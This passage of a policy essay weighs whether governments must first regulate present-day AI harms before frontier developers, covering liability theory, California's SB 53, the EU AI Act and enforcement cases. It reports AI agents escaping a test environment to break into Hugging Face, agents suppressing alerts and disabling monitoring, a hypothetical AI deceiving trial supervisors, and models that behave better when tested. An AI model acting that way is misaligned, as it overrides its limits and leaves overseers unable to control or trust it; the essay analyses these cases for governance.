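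xAI clearly fits the expected pattern, and Meta does too. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. OpenAI fits less well, since it shared the top grade while facing the Raine lawsuit, although its security incidents in 2026 suggest that the grade may have been generous. Anthropic has had no comparable scandal over children, but at that time its chatbot could not produce photographic images and had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so it also had fewer opportunities for one.

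Four companies are too few to settle the matter, because random rankings of them on each kind of safety would match exactly once in 24 tries on average. The grades are also subjective, because the experts weigh very different kinds of evidence and have more to credit when a company publishes more. Current harms are one of the index's six categories, so any match between a company's overall grade and its record on present harms is partly built in.

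The companies' published frameworks for managing severe risks depend less on graders' opinions. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI set a limit of its models answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. It would also accept a model that lied in just under half the cases on a test of honesty, which is a loose limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and requires safeguards before release when a model crosses one. Neither document concentrates on the harms in the Grok or Raine cases, so a company could follow its framework and still release a product that endangers children.

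The two kinds of safety are more likely to be connected through the people and time a company devotes to testing. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to one week so that it could launch before a Google event. That would leave less time to look for both dangerous capabilities and harmful conversations. A very small safety team at xAI would also limit both kinds of testing. An investigator in a case about present harm should ask how many people tested the product, how long they had and who could delay its release.

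## Why frontier developers may be a different problem, in kind and in time

Regulators confronted Tesla, Rite Aid and xAI after people had been harmed. The main reason to treat frontier developers separately is that their worst failures might leave nobody able to repair the damage, and might happen before governments are ready. But a government's record on cars and chatbots would be a poor guide only if regulators needed different abilities to handle these hazards, and many of the hazards seem to require the same ones.

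### How many companies there are to watch

Frontier developers are easier to regulate in one respect, because there are few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, while New York's DCWP faces thousands of employers that may or may not use hiring software. Some rules on the use of AI would apply even more widely. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

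A regulator with only a few companies to question still needs staff who understand the answers, and each of those companies can afford to fight a case for years. NHTSA had only one carmaker to deal with over Autopilot, and its enforcement was still neither quick nor strict.

The number of frontier developers may also grow. Until recently, developers improved their models mainly by using ever more computing power for pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Few companies could afford this, and regulators could track the chips and electricity it required. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warns that if progress comes increasingly from other techniques, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, more companies could reach the frontier, and in more ways. A frontier regulator would then have a problem similar to New York's, because it wouldn't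 know which companies to ask.

### What a regulator can see

Unlike a car crash, which leaves wreckage and usually a police report, a dangerous capability may show no outward sign until somebody uses it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a model can seem safe in testing and become dangerous after release, when users train it further or connect it to other tools. Removing its safeguards can cost as little as $200. Even if a developer finds a danger during its own tests and keeps the model in the laboratory, a thief could still copy it.

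Tests are weaker evidence than crash data. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues say that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. A sufficiently advanced model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Bengio and his colleagues want outside auditors to have access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development.

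Still, breaches in today's deployments can also be hidden. Job applicants can't see how a program scored them, and NHTSA depended on crash data that Tesla held. A regulator that struggled to get information from those companies, or to understand it, would probably struggle with OpenAI too. The difference is that a frontier developer may not know everything its model can do, whereas an employer knows how much weight it gives a score. If so, the power to demand documents would get the regulator only what the company had already found out, and the regulator would also need the power to order new tests.

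### Harms that happen once

NHTSA could discard hundreds of doubtful Autopilot crashes and still have enough left to show a pattern. Nobody could do that with catastrophes. Suppose that one set of safety rules leaves a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and another leaves a 0.1 per cent chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is

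0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent under the laxer rules, and

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99 per cent under the stricter ones.

An observer who first thought the two sets equally likely to be in force would, after ten quiet years, put the odds at only about 1.1 to 1 in favour of the stricter one. A regulator that waited for harm, as DCWP waited for complaints, would learn almost nothing in that time. It would have to judge a developer by the developer's tests, procedures and near misses instead.

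Regulators of present-day deployments sometimes act on warning signs already. The California DMV, for example, closed the freeways to Waymo without waiting for a fatal crash. Frontier regulation needs agencies that can do this. DCWP, which overlooked possible breaches in published audits, has shown little sign that it can.

Many ordinary harms are irreversible too. The crash that killed Naibel Benavides can't be undone, and nobody can retrieve every copy of a fake nude photograph. But after a fatal crash, the authorities can still change the cars and the law. Bengio and colleagues worry about failures that would leave no chance to make such corrections. For example, an AI system pursuing goals its makers never intended might copy itself across servers around the world, and people might permanently lose control of it. In a less extreme case, Meta's LLaMA model spread unintentionally, which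 the Centre for Future Generations cites as evidence that companies can lose control of who has their models.

If a mistake may be permanent, a regulator can't learn by making mistakes and correcting them. This makes poor detection and limited expertise more dangerous, but they are still the same problems. The risk of a permanent mistake might have more effect on officials' willingness to act, since the US government was bolder with Anthropic than with Grok.

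### When a company cannot pay for the harm

A fine or a damages award deters a company only up to the amount that it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, sets out the consequences in a simple model. Let x be the cost of the care that a company takes, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises

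x + p(x) × L

A court can't collect more than the company owns. If the company's assets, y, are smaller than L, and it is uninsured and cares only about its average return, it will instead minimise

x + p(x) × y

Suppose a developer with $50 billion could cause an accident costing $1 trillion, and spending $1 billion on safety would cut the chance of the accident from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. That would reduce the expected harm by $2 billion, so the money would be well spent. But it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $100 million, so the developer would keep the money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the same point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages have bankrupted the company, any further harm makes no difference to its finances.

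This calculation assumes strict liability, where the company pays whether or not it was careless. Shavell finds the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes enough care then owes nothing. In the example, the safety measure would be worthwhile for a company with more than $250 billion under a negligence rule and more than $500 billion under strict liability. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a stock-market value above both figures, so this limit matters less for it than for a young developer. But its shares might not be worth much after a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

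Insolvency is only one consideration in choosing between lawsuits and regulation. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell also considers who knows more about the risk, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But the victims of an engineered virus might not sue, because they might never learn that its maker had used a chatbot, and this favours regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and lawsuits deter too little.

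### Weil's repair

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't cover the worst cases, which he thinks account for most of the expected harm from AI. He proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller harm occurs.

His example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer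 that expected such awards would have a financial reason to reduce the catastrophic risk, even though no court could make it pay for the catastrophe itself.

American courts would resist this, because they normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages and dislike awards that are a large multiple of the harm. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. Tesla is still contesting $200 million in punitive damages in the Benavides case, so a developer would surely contest $2 billion. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules.

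A jury would also have to put a dollar value on the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk sooner, before any failure has shown how the system behaves. Regulators can't avoid the question, but an agency ordering another month of testing can manage with a much rougher estimate than a jury setting damages.

A deeper difficulty is that the proposal depends on near misses being common. If the developer had put the chance of a failure like the clinical trial at only one in ten, it would have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages on average, a tenth of the cost of the risk it was creating. To close that gap, the court would have to award $20 billion, which could bankrupt the company and bring back the original problem. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method doesn't work for dangers that are unlikely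 to come with a warning. He adds that a judgment may be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country. British regulators face this problem with Clearview.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. He was still advocating this in a February talk at Harvard College (2026). A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough, or found investors willing to put up the money instead. In Shavell's analysis, compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't see this, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. So insurers would need people who can judge a developer's tests, much as a regulator would.

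Even when a government has a poor enforcement record, victims and their lawyers can sue when officials would rather not act. The Benavides jury, for example, was harsher on Tesla than NHTSA had been. A frontier developer that feared juries might behave well even if it didn't respect regulators, which is a reason to doubt the causal reading of the precondition claim.

### Rules triggered by capability or by company

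Lawsuits alone are not enough, so some duties have to apply before any harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Developers face strict requirements if AI advances quickly, and the requirements relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could therefore support the same law.

Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that their system's risks stay within limits set by the government. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be prepared to license development or stop it. Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers partly because it is unclear whether governments can quickly acquire the expertise to test the models themselves. California's robotaxi permits work on a similar principle.

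Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law covers a company only when its model proves dangerous, the company has a reason not to look for dangers. The usual alternative is to base coverage on the amount of computation used in training, but this can miss powerful models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

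They propose regulating the company instead. Their sample law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. The developer might then have to report regularly whether it had found dangerous new capabilities in any of its systems and how it had looked for them, without anyone needing to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one.

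Supervising the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine a capable model that knows little biology with a weaker one that knows how to make pathogens. Companies could try to avoid the law by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious when there are so few companies to watch. They admit that they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier.

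A law could combine the two designs, using spending to determine which companies it covers and capability to determine how strict their duties are. Both designs would need a regulator able to recognise a poor safety case and willing to reject it. Company-based supervision would also bring frontier regulation closer to cases like Grok's, which involve the same company and safety staff. It would do less to connect frontier regulation with cars or hiring tools, because most of their makers would fall outside the law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't address narrow AI.

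### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this separate machinery is a mistake. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should mostly regulate how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. They expect people to stay in control of consequential decisions, helped by existing financial controls and safety rules.

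Their argument about misuse starts with how little context a model has. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people, and a criminal could still get around the refusals by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces. The better defences therefore come later, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, the equivalent would be to screen orders for the materials needed to make them.

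Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled that out. They also expect organisations to try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail early.

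If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the difference in kind disappears. Frontier AI would cause a wide range of harms through many users, and ordinary agencies would deal with most of them. The precondition claim would then lose much of its point, because regulating frontier AI would be largely the same task as regulating present-day deployments. Some harms would also be easier to trace than others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people can usually attribute a transport accident to a faulty product, but that researchers still disagree about the effects of social media, and they expect AI to produce harms of both sorts.

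The Grok affair counts against the claim that organisations hand over power cautiously. Grok failed very publicly in the same winter that the Pentagon decided to use it. An early failure like this protects people only if someone with authority treats it as a reason to stop.

Attackers need no such caution either, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify unusually strong government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such limits gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by using AI to find security holes in hospitals,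 schools and power grids. A few months could still be useful if those institutions used them to repair the holes, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early testing by governments might give defenders more time.

Resilience would require legislators to fund it and agencies to share warnings with thousands of local bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing this well. Their approach may therefore depend more on the quality of everyday administration than a licensing scheme for ten companies would. It also doesn't justify neglecting present-day harms. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI is causing now, such as deepfakes.

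### How fast capabilities and institutions grow

Even if frontier developers needed only the kind of regulator that governments already know how to build, that regulator might not be ready in time. A basic assumption of *Radical Optionality* is that institutions take a long time to build. In the EU, for example, about 63 months passed between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 and the start of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

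One way to express that delay is with the task horizon, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives a model tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is nearly six doublings in 29 months, or one about every five months.

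Estimates of the pace depend on the period. METR found a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019, but a much shorter one since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80 per cent success rate. The table applies a slower and a faster pace to the EU's law and to three enforcement cases.

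| Process | Time taken | Doublings at one per 7 months | Doublings at one per 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: proposal to powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | 9 | 16 |
| Clearview: British fine to the ruling that the ICO had jurisdiction | 41 months | 6 | 10 |
| Autopilot: start of NHTSA's investigation to the recall | 28 months | 4 | 7 |
| Waymo: cars in a construction zone to California's freeway ban | 6 days | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

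Nine doublings multiply the horizon by 512, and sixteen multiply it by about 65,000. The larger figure is too high for the AI Act's 63 months, because the faster pace began only about halfway through. It is more relevant to a law proposed now, although the pace may not last. From a starting point of 16 hours, nine more doublings would mean tasks that take a person about four working years, and sixteen would mean tasks that take more than 500. These results are so far apart that little can be settled by extrapolating over five years.

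The measure has other limits. A model that fails half the time may be of little use for work that must be correct, though it could still help an attacker who can keep trying. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related fields, and provide little direct evidence of a model's knowledge of pathogens or its willingness to deceive. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by the spring.

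A longer horizon doesn't always make a law obsolete, either. A duty to report serious incidents applies just as well to a model that can work for a week as to one that can work for an hour. Rules that depend on technical details become outdated faster. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* gives the example of the AI Act's references to "models", a word that already fit the technology less well in 2025, when developers were turning to systems and agents built from several parts.

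### Long forecasts and short ones

Some forecasters expect governments to have decades before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 from a panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050. The definition is also demanding, since AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could help someone make a virus or break into a power grid long before it could outdo nearly all lawyers and accountants. The institute says elsewhere that recent test results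 suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Bengio and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people across many critical fields within this decade or the next. That is compatible with a median forecast of 2050, because a forecaster with that median can still give an early date a 10 or 20 per cent chance. A government planning for public safety should consider that chance as well as the median.

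### One after the other, or both at once

Suppose a government needs five years to enforce its existing AI rules properly and four years to build a frontier regulator. The regulator will be ready in year nine if the government does these in sequence, or in year four if it starts both now. The choice would matter if a dangerous model appeared in year six, when only the second plan would have a regulator in place, but not if the model appeared in 2050, when both would.

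Short timelines are therefore a strong reason to start regulating frontier developers before finishing with cars and hiring software, but no reason to put off enforcing the rules on those products. The two efforts might compete for the same few specialists, which would make both slower than in the example, but even if a frontier regulator took six years to set up, it would be ready earlier than under the sequential plan.

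When time is short, existing agencies also have an advantage, because a new one needs a statute, a budget, offices and staff before it can open its first case. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, and the FTC against Rite Aid, using existing powers, without a new AI law. *Radical Optionality* recommends strengthening such powers in advance by letting officials collect information from developers and update legal definitions faster than a legislature can.

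But an existing agency keeps its reputation when it takes on a new task. If the FTC or the European Commission supervised frontier developers, the carry-over in the earlier calculation would probably be closer to 0.9 than to 0.3. The less time a government has, the more likely it is to rely on agencies whose conduct developers are already watching.

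## Which frontier rules came into force, and how they have been enforced

On the causal reading of the precondition claim, a government can't control frontier developers until it has regulated today's deployments effectively, so frontier rules adopted before then should fail. Several governments have now adopted such rules without first fixing the weaknesses in New York's hiring law or in federal oversight of Tesla. Their experience is only a short test of this prediction, because the first of the American state laws took effect in January 2026.

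The causal reading is about whether a rule changes how developers behave. A new statute can't refute it, because an agency may never enforce the statute, and an open investigation can't either, because the developer may outlast it.

### The order in each place

| Jurisdiction | Main rule for present-day uses | Main frontier rule | Use of the frontier rule by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
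| EU | Data protection law, in use against Clearview since 2021; AI Act duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 and August 2028 | AI Act duties on general-purpose models, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Information requests in August and November; no reported fine |
| California | Unfair Competition Law, decades old | SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | No reported penalty |
| New York | New York City's Local Law 144, since July 2023 | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
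| Illinois | Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 | SB 315, with yearly audits from 2028 | None reported |
| US federal government | Section 5 of the FTC Act, decades old; vehicle safety law | No statute; export controls; a voluntary accord since September 2026 | Export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, later lifted |
| UK | Data protection law; Online Safety Act, which Ofcom was enforcing by January 2026 | No statute; testing that developers agree to | Nothing to enforce |

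None of these governments waited to build a strong record of regulating present-day AI before turning to frontier developers. The EU even delayed some of its rules on present-day uses. The AI Act classes hiring software, among other things, as high-risk, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for such uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One of these duties, to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights, applies from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The European Commission can therefore question OpenAI about its most advanced models more than a year before employers have to follow the Act's rules on hiring software.

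The overall order in the EU is mixed, however. Data protection law is much older than the AI Act, and the Act's bans on certain practices came before its powers over general-purpose models. For OpenAI, the frontier rules came first. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that on 31 August the Commission brought ChatGPT under the stricter part of the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 per cent of global revenue, and gave the company until the end of December to comply. The Commission's AI Act powers over OpenAI had begun four weeks earlier.

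The EU is still a poor example of a regulator acting without a reputation. The Commission had fined the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July, and X the previous December. Neither penalty concerned a frontier model, but both showed OpenAI that the Commission was prepared to fine large foreign companies. At most, the EU's experience could show that a regulator can build its reputation by enforcing rules outside AI.

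New York has followed the order that supporters of the precondition claim would recommend, with a law on hiring software in 2023 and one on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, in 2027. But the first is a city law, which the city hardly enforced, and the second is a state law. If the RAISE Act works well, that will be some evidence against the causal reading of the claim, though a defender could reply that companies don't predict how a state will enforce its laws from how its largest city does.

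### What the state laws require

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large and have heavier duties. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, put it into practice and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the model's abilities, limitations and safety tests.

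All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who disclose catastrophic risks can sue if the company retaliates. Only the attorney general can sue over the other duties, for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 leaves developers to decide how to manage the risks. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) contrast it with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. That bill would have created new liability for harm and required developers to build in a way to shut their models down. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53's approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose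 the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims.

Legislators made compliance harder to check as they amended the bill. A California Assembly committee's analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The cut in the fine may have mattered least, because a developer that could save $20 million by skipping safety tests would still come out ahead after paying either amount.

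SB 53 partly avoids New York City's problem with silent employers. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their own models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The normal interval is three months, so the office can notice when a summary doesn't arrive. But a company that made no assessment might argue that the word "any" means it had nothing to send. The public can check even less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports are exempt from public-records law, and that the governor and legislature get only an anonymised annual report about them.

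New York and Illinois have similar laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its fines, like SB 53's, are capped at a dollar amount.

Illinois goes further than California by requiring independent audits every year from 2028. California's legislators included outside audits in SB 1047 but left them out of SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, expects that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Audits would give officials a source of information besides the company, but officials could still miss breaches. New York City's reviewers overlooked most of the possible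 breaches in bias audit reports that were already public.

### A complaint in February and an attack in July

The first known accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the commitments had been voluntary, breaking them might only have embarrassed the company. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

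California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the complaint. Outsiders can't tell whether he examined it and found no breach or never looked at it, and the watchdog can't itself sue OpenAI. In that respect, a frontier developer's critics are in no better position than job applicants in New York City.

A much more serious incident followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

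Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, even though an AI developer had lost control of its own agents. This is because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents at Hugging Face had damaged a company's security instead. The definition also includes theft of a model's core data and harm from a catastrophic risk, neither of which fits the attack well. The law didn't cover similar intrusions by models from Anthropic and Meta either, according to Pho's article in Mission Local.

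The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to defeat safety controls. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That sounds closer to what SB 53 covers, although a court might have to decide whether disabling a monitor amounts to deceiving the people who rely on it.

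In the Hugging Face case, enforcement failed at the second step, authority. OpenAI had admitted what happened, so detection wasn't the obstacle, and a more feared attorney general would have been bound by the same legal definition. The causal reading can't explain this failure. The evidential reading explains it a little better, because deference to industry might produce both narrow laws and timid enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after the technology industry objected to it.

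The gap is easy to repair. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while they are still training or evaluating a model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, which include continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The duty OpenAI requested would add little burden for the company, since it says it has already strengthened its monitoring, and the duty would bind its rivals too. But OpenAI would have had little reason to work on the wording of a statute if it expected no enforcement.

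### California sues under older law

Other officials reacted sooner than California did. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Alabama, which had joined the letter, announced a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the start of October, and sued on 16 November.

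His suit makes two claims, neither of which depends on the definition in SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents into other organisations' systems. It also claims that the way OpenAI tests models is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

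Bonta also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court treats as one violation. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing. If each of them counted as one violation, the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would owe

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

which is less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Californian users and counted each as a violation, the same formula would give $500 million. An old consumer law could thus threaten a frontier developer with far more than the law that California wrote for frontier developers. A court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models might be worth more to the public than either sum.

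The complaint also says that OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, so California is now using an intrusion into another country's systems as evidence in its own case. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such cases, mentions access to a Medicare portal among OpenAI's incidents. This may be the same incident, since Australia's public health insurance is called Medicare, but the American programme for older people has the same name.

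No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. His objection has some force, because much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, and a rival might conclude that it is safer to disclose less. Bonta would probably reply that the known cases are only part of the problem. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, so nobody outside the company knows how many such attacks there have been.

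Bonta also began investigating Grok's sexual images in January. He has reported no lawsuit or penalty in that case, yet he sued OpenAI within four months of the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who used his handling of Grok to predict his response to a frontier hazard would have underestimated it. This counts against the evidential reading, but only weakly, because it rests on two cases from one official and the cases differ in other ways. OpenAI had published a good deal about its own failure, whereas xAI blames users for getting around its safeguards.

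The suit also counts against the idea that governments won't confront companies they depend on. California attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the AI industry in 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports, and half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. However, an elected attorney general gains votes from a popular lawsuit and doesn't have to balance the budget.

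The practical reading gets more support from California. In 2025 Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). People hired for chatbot cases could also help with OpenAI's test logs. The Office of Emergency Services didn't have to acquire frontier expertise through work on hiring software or cars, because Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, joined it from the University of Oxford. But another of the report's co-writers has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI, so the state is competing for a small group of people.

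### The Commission's questions

The European Commission started using its AI Act powers within weeks of receiving them. In late August its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent developers two sets of information requests. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the training data summaries the Act requires, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

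A request for information must include a deadline and a warning that the company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. NHTSA also began by sending letters to Tesla, and the correspondence went on for years. Unlike NHTSA, the AI Office can find a breach without first proving that a model is defective, because developers have to show that they follow certain procedures.

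In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the earlier supervision very cooperative. He represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, so he has seen the change firsthand. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could make it less dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

The first requests dealt more with general duties than with particular incidents. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon she wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act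 requires, but the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that developers don't always know what their agents are doing.

This last remark describes a harder problem than Cruise's missing video or Tesla's incomplete crash data. A larger fine won't produce a record the company doesn't have, though it could make the company keep better ones. According to Uuk, the Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor for technical reasons.

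Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. They are likely to disagree about timing, among other things. Virkkunen describes monitoring as a duty that begins once a model is on the market, but at least one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released to the public. If a court accepted that the Act does not apply before a model is on the market, European law would have much the same gap as California's, since neither would cover an accident during development. The British data protection regulator spent more than three years arguing with Clearview over a similar question about whether the law applied.

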